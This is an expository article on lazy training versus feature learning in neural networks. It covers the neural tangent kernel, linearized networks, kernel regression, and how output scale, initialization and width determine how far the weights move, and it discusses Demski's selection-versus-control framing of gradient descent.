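# Lazy training, feature learning and how far neural networks move from their initial weights

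## Training as a search among networks or as the adjustment of one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function does something useful, such as telling photographs of cars from photographs of bicycles. The weights start out random, and training changes them in a long series of small steps. How far they move varies a lot. Some networks learn their task while the weights hardly leave their starting values, which researchers call lazy training. Others change their internal representation of the data as they learn, which is called feature learning. The distance between the initial and final weights is easy to measure, and people have used it to argue about what kind of process training is.

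### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights. In the simplest designs, the input passes through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and an extra number called the bias (which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026), the most popular such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's width is its number of neurons. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a given input are the network's representation of that input.

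Each value of θ gives one function, and changing θ usually changes the function. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a single hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like. His result covers smooth S-shaped nonlinearities, and later theorems extend it. His proof guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no way to find them, so finding them is left to training.

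Training needs a score. The loss, L(θ), measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. A common choice is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope and repeats:

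θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers, which makes the method practical for networks with billions of weights.

The network f(x; a, w) = a · max(0, wx) has one hidden neuron and two weights, so its training can be followed by hand. Suppose it is trained on a single example, with input 1 and desired output 2. As long as w is positive, the loss is (aw − 2)². If both weights start at 1, the output is 1 and the loss is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights to 1.2. The output is now 1.44 and the loss 0.31. Another step takes both weights to about 1.33 and the loss to 0.05, and the weights soon settle at about 1.41, the square root of 2.

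The full gradient is an average over all training examples, so each step would require a pass through the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or, more often, a small batch. Each step takes less computation but is noisier. Bandeira and colleagues explain that with a small enough learning rate, the weights end up near a local minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss, though a distant point might have a lower loss. If the rate is too large, the noise can keep them from settling there.

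The starting weights, or initialization, are drawn at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. The randomness matters because two neurons in a layer that began with identical weights would receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other. The size of the weights matters too, because a neuron that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight, produces a total whose typical size grows like √n. The initial weights therefore have to shrink like 1/√n to stop signals exploding in wide layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, trace this rule to work by Yann LeCun and others in 1998.

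### Weight space and function space

Every setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has as many dimensions as the network has weights. For the two-weight network, this space is a plane. Training traces a path through weight space, and Simon and colleagues compare training to the movement of a physical object, with gradients as the forces. In function space, by contrast, each point is a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights produce it.

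Different points in weight space can correspond to the same point in function space. In the small network above, any positive a and w whose product is 2 give the same function. Similarly, a network that starts at a = 2 and w = 0.5 computes the same function as the one that started at a = 1 and w = 1, because both products are 1. Gradient descent at the same learning rate takes this second network to about a = 2.12 and w = 0.94. Both runs start with the same function and end with the same new one, but the first network moves a distance of 0.59 in weight space and the second moves 0.46.

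Larger networks have a great deal of this redundancy. For example, swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space but the same function (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). Weight space therefore splits into classes of equivalent networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) defines each class as a single function together with all the weight settings that produce it.

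A second source of slack is that modern networks are usually overparametrized, meaning that they have more weights than the training data can determine. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this exact for a smooth network function with D weights and q outputs, trained on N examples. For almost every training set, either no weight settings give zero loss, or those that do form a surface of dimension D − qN. In the two-weight example, the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the curve aw = 2. A network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, would have a zero-loss surface of 500,000 dimensions, if it can fit the images at all.

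Points on that surface give the same outputs on the training examples but can give different outputs on other inputs. Some will handle new images well and others badly. They all have the same training loss, so where a run ends up depends on where it began and how it moved. Why the endpoints tend to be good is still one of the field's central open questions, according to Bandeira and colleagues.

### Selection and control

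The crudest way to find good weights would be to try every possible setting. If each weight could take just ten values, a network with D weights would have 10^D settings, which is a trillion for twelve weights. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, give this number of settings as the reason why learning methods improve one setting step by step. One could regard the stepwise method as a more efficient search through candidates, or as correcting a single network until it works, which isn't really searching.

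*Selection vs Control*, by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019), provides a vocabulary for this disagreement. Demski was responding to an essay on "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that themselves run an optimization process, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea that an optimizer's power lies in how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objected that "space of possibilities" means two different things.

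The standard example of selection is simulated annealing. The algorithm makes a random change to a candidate solution and checks the score. It keeps improvements and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, though less often as the run goes on. At the end it outputs a single candidate. Demski's example of a candidate is a particular combination of weights for a neural network. The algorithm could in principle generate any element of the search space. How good a candidate is does not depend on which ones the algorithm tried before, and bad candidates waste only the time spent on them. The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects the rest.

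The example of control is a heat-seeking missile, whose guidance system must turn sensor readings into movements of its fins or thrusters. The missile flies only once, so the system can't try many flights and keep the best. Each correction also changes which corrections are possible later, so a bad turn early on may put the target out of reach. The target it hits is small only compared with the places it would have gone had it steered differently. Those other flights never happen, so the space of possibilities is counterfactual.

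This distinction matters for measuring how much optimization took place. You can measure a selection process by drawing a random element from the space and comparing it with the one the process chose. For a controller, such as one that steers a missile, you first have to decide what the missile would have done unsteered, and there may be no single right answer. The goal can also be open to interpretation, because nothing inside a controller has to represent it.

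Demski offers no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control, and finds a counterexample to each criterion the post considers. One criterion is quality of feedback, since selection processes can usually evaluate an option outright, while controllers learn the full outcome only when it is too late. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The best candidate in the post is the difference between offline optimization, where only the final result matters, and online optimization, where every result along the way matters. The counterexample is evolution by natural selection, which runs online but which Demski considers an obvious case of selection.

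### Where gradient descent belongs

Demski groups gradient descent with simulated annealing. The post describes stochastic gradient descent as a search algorithm with imperfect feedback, and Demski places it "solidly on the 'selection process' side of things." Someone new to these two examples might group it with the missile instead, because it follows one path through weight space and corrects course using a signal at each point.

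The offline criterion shows why. Gradient descent can run for millions of steps while the network is useless, as long as the final network is good, whereas a missile has to work throughout its flight. Although gradient descent considers only small changes to its current point, Demski argues that every option remains available throughout and that a local search merely restricts itself to a short list. Choosing what to try next does resemble steering, since each evaluation takes computing time and a clever choice saves some. Demski therefore describes local search as a controller inside a search, there to make the search efficient. Demski's follow-up post, *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), treats backpropagation as an efficient form of hill-climbing. It adds that selection has an evaluation function to consult, which a controller lacks, and in gradient descent that function is the loss.

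The blog post *Optimisation* (2026) lists gradient descent as a selective process, alongside the evolution of antibiotic resistance in bacteria. A reader objected in the comments that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another commenter replied that it selects among all possible local steps, with the slope of the loss as the criterion.

There is a precise version of that reply. Vastola and colleagues begin from the problem of choosing the step Δθ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

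‖Δθ‖² / 2η + L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · Δθ

The first term penalizes the length of the step, and the other two give a linear prediction of the loss after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δθ = −η∇L(θ), which is gradient descent. So each update is the best of all possible steps by this standard. But the steps are compared only within a linear approximation. Gradient descent doesn't construct the networks that the rejected steps would produce or measure their loss, whereas simulated annealing does both. The objector therefore has a point if a search must construct its candidates before rejecting them.

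The same derivation can also support the opposite view. Vastola and colleagues treat a whole training run as a problem in optimal control, where the aim is to find the path through weight space that minimizes the total penalty for fast movement and high loss. Gradient descent is the solution when the future is heavily discounted. Planning further ahead yields momentum, a common refinement in which each step carries over part of the previous one. In their example with two valleys, gradient descent settles in the shallower one, while the path planned further ahead climbs out and reaches the deeper one.

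Near the end of the post, Demski concedes that selection and control may be two types of analysis rather than two types of optimizer, and that either can apply to the same process. This is consistent with both treatments of training working. Looking inside a controller for its beliefs and plans treats it as selection. Asking how a trained network will perform on unseen data treats the training algorithm as a controller with only one chance in the real world. A commenter who co-wrote the mesa-optimizer essay endorsed this reading, and Demski admitted to being "probably still somewhat confused" about the issue.

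Engineers usually do select among networks. They train several with different learning rates or widths, compare them on held-out data, and keep the best, a routine that Bandeira and colleagues recommend. The dispute is about whether a single training run also selects among many networks or adjusts one. The distance between the initial and final weights seems to be evidence, since a search over many candidates might be expected to finish far from where it began, while a short distance suggests a few corrections to an existing network. Whether a short distance does show that training adjusted one network rather than selecting it from many depends on premises about distance and about search that are easy to conflate.

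## The neural tangent kernel and the linearized network

If the weights barely move during training, a straight-line approximation made at the starting point may describe the whole run. Let θ₀ be the initial weights, and let ∇f(x; θ₀) be the gradient of the network's output on input x. This lists how fast the output rises as each weight increases, just as the gradient of the loss does for the loss. The linearized network is

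f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first term is the output before training. The second is the effect of changing the weights, assuming the slopes keep their initial values.

Linearizing the one-neuron network a · max(0, wx) leaves out the product of the weight changes. The network starts with both weights at 1 and has to output 2 on the input 1. Both slopes at the start are 1, so if the weights change by Δa and Δw, the linearized output is 1 + Δa + Δw. The true output is (1 + Δa)(1 + Δw), which is larger by ΔaΔw. Gradient descent on the linearized version takes both weights to 1.5, where the real network would output 2.25. The approximation is poor because the real network's weights have to change by about 40% to output 2. If the desired output were 1.02, each weight would need to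 rise by only 0.01, and the missing product would be 0.0001.

The linearized network is linear in its weights but not in its inputs. On a general input x, the linearized one-neuron network computes max(0, x) · (1 + Δa + Δw), which still has a kink at zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out the case of one wide hidden layer. Changing a neuron's output weight adds to the output a multiple of that neuron's response to x, and changing its input weights adds multiples of x times the slope of the response. These terms are all nonlinear in x, so the linearized network is linear regression on a huge set of fixed nonlinear features, one for each weight, and it can fit curved functions.

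### How training on one input changes the output on another

Gradient descent with smaller and smaller steps approaches a continuous motion called gradient flow, which is easier to analyse. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive its effect on the outputs in a few lines. Take the squared loss, ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))², where yⱼ is the desired output on training input xⱼ. The weights then move at the rate

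dθ/dt = Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) ∇f(xⱼ)

Each training example contributes its own gradient, multiplied by its current error. By the chain rule, the output on any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much training on x′ changes the output on x. A step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x if the two gradients point in similar directions, and leaves it unchanged to first order if they are perpendicular. For losses other than the squared loss, the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error in the formula.

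The equation is exact for networks of any width. One difficulty is that K depends on the weights, so it changes as they do. In the one-neuron example, K(1, 1) is a² + w², which doubles from 2 to 4 over the run. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out two more difficulties: K is random because the initial weights are, and it is a sum over every weight, of which the largest networks have trillions. Linearizing the network removes the first difficulty, because the linearized network's gradients never change and K therefore keeps its initial value.

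### Kernel regression

A fixed K turns training into an old statistical method called kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new input from its similarity to inputs with known values. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and it has to be an inner product of some list of features of each. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the m training inputs:

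g(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₘK(x, xₘ)

The coefficients are the values that make g correct on all the training inputs. Suppose there are two training inputs, each with a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to the other, and the desired outputs are 3 and 0. Then 2c₁ + c₂ = 3 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 0, so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1. A new input with similarities of 1.5 and 0.5 to the two training inputs gets the prediction 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

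In general, let X stand for all the training inputs, y for their desired outputs, K(X, X) for the m-by-m table of similarities among them, and K(x, X) for the row of similarities between x and each of them. Solving for the coefficients gives g(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y. With squared loss, the output of the linearized network has almost the same form when training ends:

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

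Here f₀ is the function the network computed before training. Training adds to it a kernel regression on the initial errors. The kernel comes from the architecture and the initial weights, whereas statisticians usually choose one by hand. The answer can be calculated directly, without running gradient descent, but inverting the table takes a lot of computation. Golikov and colleagues consider the direct calculation feasible for up to about 10,000 training examples and infeasible for 100,000.

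The table K(X, X) also sets the speed of learning. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the training set, and under gradient flow that pattern shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. In the two-input example, the part of the error that the two inputs share has eigenvalue 3 and the part in which they differ has eigenvalue 1. By time 1, the shared part has shrunk to 5% of its initial size and the difference to 37%. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which introduced the NTK, reports a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108 on 512 images of handwritten digits, so the first pattern shrinks about 42 times as fast as the second. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow patterns tend to be noisier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that if an eigenvalue is zero, the linearized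 network cannot correct that pattern at all.

### Why gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

When many weight settings fit the training data, gradient descent on the linearized network with squared loss ends at the one closest to where it started.

Suppose a linearized network has three weights and one training example. The gradient features on this example, which are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), are (1, 2, 2), and the initial output is 9 too low. Any weight change (Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃) with Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ + 2Δ₃ = 9 corrects the error. Every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), so the total change is too. Since 1² + 2² + 2² = 9, the multiple that corrects the error is 1, and the weights change by (1, 2, 2), a distance of 3. Changing only the first weight, by 9, would also fit the example but would move the weights a distance of 9.

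No solution is nearer than (1, 2, 2). Any other solution differs from it by a vector that leaves the output on the training example unchanged and is therefore perpendicular to (1, 2, 2). For (9, 0, 0), the difference is (8, −2, −2), and its inner product with (1, 2, 2) is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of (9, 0, 0) is the squared length of (1, 2, 2) plus that of the difference, or 9 + 72 = 81.

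The choice of solution affects predictions on other inputs. Suppose a second input has gradient features (2, 0, 1). Its kernel value with the training example is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. Training adds the training example's features, (1, 2, 2), to the weights, so the output on the second input rises by 4. The change (9, 0, 0) would have raised it by 18.

With more training examples, each step is a combination of their gradient features, so the weights stay in the set of points that such combinations can reach from θ₀. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) use this in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* to show that training ends at the solution nearest θ₀, because only one point in the set fits all the data. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same point, since each random batch uses some of the same features. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training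 and Adaptation* (2025) gives a formula for this point that depends only on the data and the starting weights.

In the linearized network, infinitely many weight settings fit the data, and gradient descent reliably finds the one closest to the initial weights without constructing any of the others. It finds the closest one because every step lies in the span of the training gradients. The short distance is therefore no separate evidence of how many candidates training evaluated, which matters when asking whether training selects a solution from many or steers the weights toward one.

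"Nearest" also depends on the learning rates. Misiakiewicz and Montanari allow different groups of weights to have different rates and find that gradient descent then minimizes a weighted distance, in which changes to fast-learning weights count less. If the first weight in the example above learned four times as fast as the other two, the weights would change by (3, 1.5, 1.5). This change has length of about 3.67, so the solution is no longer the nearest in ordinary distance, and the output on the second input would rise by 7.5.

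The loss matters more. The squared loss reaches its minimum at a particular output, but the logistic loss, which is common in classification, keeps falling as the output on the correct side grows. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that the weights of a linear model therefore grow forever when the classes are separable. Their direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the two classes, but no finite weights minimize the loss, so there is no minimizer nearest to the initial weights.

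A real network departs from its linearization as its weights move, so these results don't automatically apply to it. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a conjecture that in overparametrized networks the surface of zero-loss solutions passes close to most starting points, and that gradient descent soon reaches a nearby part of it. They stress that nobody knows the precise conditions under which this holds. The conjecture can fail, for instance, when the output depends on only a few of the many weights. They show that a solution close to the linearized one exists if the gradients change slowly enough over the distance the weights have to move during training.

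### What happens at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues proved that very wide networks meet the requirement of a fixed kernel. They considered fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. They drew each weight from a bell curve with variance 1 and divided the weighted sum entering each neuron by the square root of the number of inputs. They then let the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another and obtained two results:

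- At initialization, the kernel approaches a fixed function. It depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on which random weights the network happened to get.
- The kernel stays at that limit over any fixed stretch of training, provided that the accumulated error signal stays bounded. With squared loss it does, because the error only falls.

The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU. Jacot and colleagues suspected that smoothness was unnecessary, and they used ReLU in their experiments. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) calls the original proof slightly heuristic. Golikov and colleagues describe later proofs that cover a much wider class of architectures, including transformers.

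A network with a single input number and one hidden layer of n neurons shows why the theorem works. Its output is (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx), where φ is the nonlinearity. Multiplying the gradients together gives

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢx) φ(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢx) φ′(wᵢx′) xx′]

The tangent kernel is an average over n independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as n grows. The slope with respect to each weight contains the factor 1/√n, so each weight moves by an amount of that order and the kernel barely changes. The output still changes, because each neuron alters it by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and the n neurons together alter it by an amount of order 1.

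For ReLU, if x and x′ have the same sign, half the neurons are active on both, and each of the two terms averages to xx′/2. If the signs differ, no neuron is active on both inputs. So K(x, x′) is xx′ when the signs agree and zero otherwise. Suppose we train this infinitely wide network on one example, with input 1 and desired output 2. Kernel regression predicts 2x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

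That is the average prediction over many random starts. A single network also keeps a trace of its own start, as a rearrangement of the closed-form solution makes visible:

f_∞(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

The part in brackets is a random function. It is zero on the training inputs, where training has removed all the error, but usually not elsewhere. In the ReLU example, it is zero for all positive inputs, because the initial function is a straight line there and training corrects its slope. Training on the input 1 doesn't change the function for negative inputs, so each network keeps its initial slope there, which is random with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Two such networks with different starting weights would therefore give different outputs on every negative input, even though they share the same kernel and training data.

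*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) puts this in Bayesian terms. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The trained network makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process model that uses the network's random initial function as its prior mean (the best guess before seeing data), uses K as the covariance between function values, and assumes the training labels are free of noise. Few people would choose a random function as their prior mean, so the paper offers a modified network that replaces it with a chosen one.

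Real networks have finite width, so Jacot and colleagues tested how closely they follow the infinite-width limit. They compared the kernels of four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000, before training and after 200 steps. The narrower networks' kernels varied more between random starts and grew noticeably during training, while the wider networks' kernels stayed almost fixed.

### From function space to weight space

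The theorem describes how the function changes, and *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also describes how the weights change. It proves that a wide network and its linearization stay close throughout training, with a gap between their outputs that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows. The change in the kernel has the same bound. Under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, the total distance the weights move stays bounded as the network gets wider, while the length of the initial weight vector grows without bound, so the relative distance tends to zero. In the paper's experiments, the relative change was of order 1/√n for the first and last layers and 1/n for the layers in between.

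The proof depends on several conditions:

- **Width.** All hidden layers grow together, and the network has to be wide enough for the given training set. In the experiments, the gap from the linearization grew with the amount of data and shrank with width.
- **Learning rate.** It must be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where the λs are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel on the training set. For the two-input kernel above, with eigenvalues 1 and 3, the threshold would be 0.5.
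- **Kernel and data.** The smallest eigenvalue must be positive, so that no pattern of errors is beyond correction. The training inputs must all be different.
- **Nonlinearity.** Its slope must be bounded and change without jumps, which again leaves out ReLU in the proof but not in the experiments.
- **Loss.** The theorem is for squared loss.

Whether a wide network behaves linearly in its weights also depends on how the learning rate scales with width. Most practitioners leave out the explicit factor 1/√n and draw smaller initial weights instead. Golikov and colleagues show that the kernel then grows in proportion to the width, and that one can't expect it to stay constant if the learning rate remains the same. Lee and colleagues recover the linear behaviour in this setting by shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/n.

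Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, penalizes a network for assigning low probability to the correct class. As with the logistic loss, no finite outputs minimize it. Lee and colleagues derived the equations of the linearized network for this loss but had to solve them numerically. They found that the outputs keep growing late in training, and that a network that has already drifted from its linearization can drift much further. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that if the kernel's eigenvalues stay above some positive constant, the outputs on the training inputs tend to infinity. Some weights must then diverge too, so the kernel does not converge during training as it does for regression. A wide classifier can still follow its linearization for a limited time.

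When the conditions roughly hold, the linearized network closely matches the original. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 small photographs in two classes, and the linearized equations predicted well how individual outputs and weights changed during training. They also trained a wide residual network, an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With squared loss, its training curves closely matched those of its linearization. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, caution that practical networks are often far from this limit.

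### Training only the last layer

A simpler way to get a model that is linear in its trainable weights is to freeze every layer except the last. The hidden layers then supply a fixed set of random features, and the output is exactly a weighted sum of them, at any width and for any size of weight change. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* calls such networks "weakly-trained" and those in which all the weights change "fully-trained". Both kinds lead to kernel regression, but with different kernels.

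The last-layer kernel is the inner product of the final hidden representations of two inputs. The full tangent kernel adds a term for the weights of each earlier layer. Jacot and colleagues identify these extra terms with learning in the lower layers. In a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, training only the last layer uses 1,000 features (ignoring biases), and training the input weights as well adds another 784,000.

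The last-layer kernel and the full tangent kernel can generalize differently. Suppose a wide network has one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, and two inputs have equal length and are at right angles to each other. By the formulas in Lee and colleagues, the similarity between the two inputs under the last-layer kernel is about 32% of each input's similarity to itself. Under the full tangent kernel it is only 16%, because the term for the input weights increases each input's similarity to itself but adds nothing to the similarity between the two, whose inner product is zero. Training on one input therefore changes the output for the other half as much, relative to the change for the trained input, when all the weights can change as when only the last layer can.

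Training only the last layer and training the whole network also produce different distributions of functions across random initializations. In the infinite-width limit, the last-layer kernel is the covariance of the functions that random networks compute before training. Lee and colleagues show that training only the last layers of many random networks gives samples from the exact Bayesian posterior, with the untrained networks as the prior. Full training also gives a Gaussian distribution of functions, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. In an ensemble of 100 fully trained networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192, the spread of predictions followed the formula for full training and differed visibly from the spread of the Bayesian posterior.

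The hidden weights therefore do move during lazy training, and together they account for part of the change in the output. But each hidden neuron's response to a given input changes by an amount that vanishes as the layer gets wider, so the representation stays close to the random one the network started with.

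## What makes training lazy

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" and traced the behaviour to the scale of the model's output. Almost any smooth model with adjustable weights, including narrow networks and models that aren't neural networks, trains lazily if its initial output is zero and you multiply its output by a large enough number.

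At first, any model trains almost identically to its linearization around the initial weights. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the two training paths stay close until training stops. This requires the model to fit the data before the gradient of its output with respect to its weights changes much.

### Comparing the loss with the slopes

Let f(θ) now stand for the list of outputs on all the training inputs, and let Df be the table of their slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The second derivative, D²f, measures how fast those slopes change as the weights change. Double bars denote size.

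One step of gradient descent with a small learning rate η moves the weights a distance of η‖∇L‖. The loss falls by about η‖∇L‖², which as a fraction of the loss is η‖∇L‖²/L. The slopes change by at most η‖∇L‖ · ‖D²f‖, which as a fraction of their size is η‖∇L‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖. Training is lazy when the loss changes by a much larger fraction than the slopes do. After cancelling η‖∇L‖, the condition is

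‖∇L‖ / L ≫ ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖

With the squared loss, L = ½‖f − y‖², and its gradient has a size of about ‖Df‖ · ‖f − y‖. Substituting these and ignoring a factor of 2 gives

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

The error divided by the slopes, ‖f − y‖/‖Df‖, is roughly the distance the weights must move to fit the data. The ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖ is the fraction by which the slopes change per unit of distance. Their product, κ, therefore estimates the fraction by which the slopes change before the model fits the data.

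A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearization after K suitably small steps. They prove that the gap, as a fraction of the initial error, is at most K² times a quantity of the same form as κ. This bound grows with K, so they count the number of steps among the choices that can make training lazy.

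### A large output scale

Multiplying the output by α multiplies both Df and D²f by α. κ has one factor of D²f in its numerator and two of Df in its denominator, so it falls in proportion to 1/α as long as the initial error doesn't grow. An initial output of zero guarantees this, because zero times α is still zero.

Chizat and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole training runs. They divide the loss by α², which keeps the speed of learning about the same for every α. Over any fixed stretch of training, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α. They differ from the linearized model's weights by order 1/α², and the two models' outputs differ by order 1/α. If the model has enough weights to correct any pattern of errors, and the loss curves upward everywhere at least as much as some parabola, the weights move only a distance of order 1/α however long training lasts. The difference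 between the two models' weights is then of order log α/α².

The one-neuron network shows these rates. On the input 1 it outputs the product ab of its two weights (the input weight is now b). Both weights start at 1, so subtracting the initial output and multiplying by α gives the predictor α(ab − 1). The target is 1. The weights stay equal during training, which ends when ab = 1 + 1/α, so each weight ends at √(1 + 1/α). The linearized predictor is α(Δa + Δb), and each of its weights moves by 1/(2α). The tangent kernel is α²(a² + b²), which grows by a fraction 1/α during training.

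| Output scale α | Distance the weights move | Final gap from the linearized weights | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.121 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.0017 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.000018 | 1% |

From α = 10 to α = 100, the distance falls by a factor of about 10 and the gap by a factor of about 100. Here κ is 1/(2α), or 0.005 at α = 100, which matches the slopes' change of about 0.5%. The kernel changes by twice that fraction because it is a product of two slopes.

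Without the subtraction, training in this example isn't lazy. With the predictor 100ab, the initial output is 100 and the target is still 1, so the weights have to shrink from 1 to 0.1. They move a distance of 1.27, and the kernel shrinks by 99%. To make the initial output of real networks zero, Chizat and colleagues either subtract it, as above, or build the network from two halves that start with identical weights and contribute to the output with opposite signs.

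A large output scale can also prevent a model from finding the best weights. Chizat and colleagues prove that if a model has too few weights to fit every training output, lazy training still converges, but in general only to a local minimum near the initial weights. The model stays there because of the output scale, even though weights farther away may have a lower loss.

### Large initial weights

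In a ReLU network with q layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. Chizat and colleagues show that multiplying the initial weights by λ therefore has the same effect on κ as an output scale of λ^q. Again, the initial output must not grow with the weights.

Suppose the one-neuron network starts at a = b = 10, its output is ab − 100, and the target is 1. Each weight rises to √101, or about 10.05. The kernel grows by 1%, from 200 to 202, as it did with weights of 1 and an output scale of 100. Together the weights move a distance of 0.07, ten times as far as in that case, but they also started ten times as large, so the relative distance is 0.5% in both. Absolute distances are therefore hard to compare between networks that start with weights of different sizes.

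Chizat and colleagues illustrate the effect by training a network with a hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons on data generated by a three-neuron network. When the initial weights were small, the neurons turned until they lined up with the three that generated the data. When the initial weights were large, the neurons fitted the data almost without moving. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves a model's training equations exactly and finds the same two extremes, with feature learning as the initial scale goes to zero and lazy training as it goes to infinity.

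### Large width

Width makes training lazy only in combination with a suitable output factor. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons whose output is c times the sum of the neurons' contributions, where c may depend on m. Chizat and colleagues estimate each ingredient of κ:

- The m neurons each have slopes of order c, so ‖Df‖² is of order mc².
- A neuron's slopes depend only on its own weights, so ‖D²f‖ is set by the single most curved neuron and is of order c.
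- The neurons' initial contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the initial output is of order c√m.

κ is therefore at most of order 1/√m + ‖y‖/(mc). With an output factor c of 1/√m, which matches the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, both terms shrink like 1/√m and wide networks become lazy. With a factor of 1/m, the second term stays at ‖y‖ however wide the network is. Networks with this scaling are called mean-field networks and can learn features at any width.

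The factor c also determines how far each neuron moves. Suppose the input is 1, every neuron is active, and each neuron has one trainable weight of typical size 1 and a fixed output weight of +1 or −1. The slope of the output with respect to each trainable weight is then c or −c. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent moves every trainable weight by the same amount d, up if the neuron's output weight is +1 and down if it is −1. This raises the output by mcd, so d = 1/(mc).

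With an output factor of 1/√m, each of the m weights moves by 1/√m. The squared distance is m × (1/√m)² = 1, so the weight vector moves a distance of 1 at any width m. At m = 10,000, each weight changes by 0.01. The initial weight vector has a length of about 100, so it moves by about 1% of its length.

With a factor of 1/m, each weight has to move by 1, which is about its initial size. The total distance is √m, or 100 at m = 10,000, and the relative distance is about 100%. Movements this large can switch neurons on or off, so the assumption of fixed slopes fails and the hidden representation changes. The slopes are also smaller, so the learning rate must be m times as large to train at the same speed.

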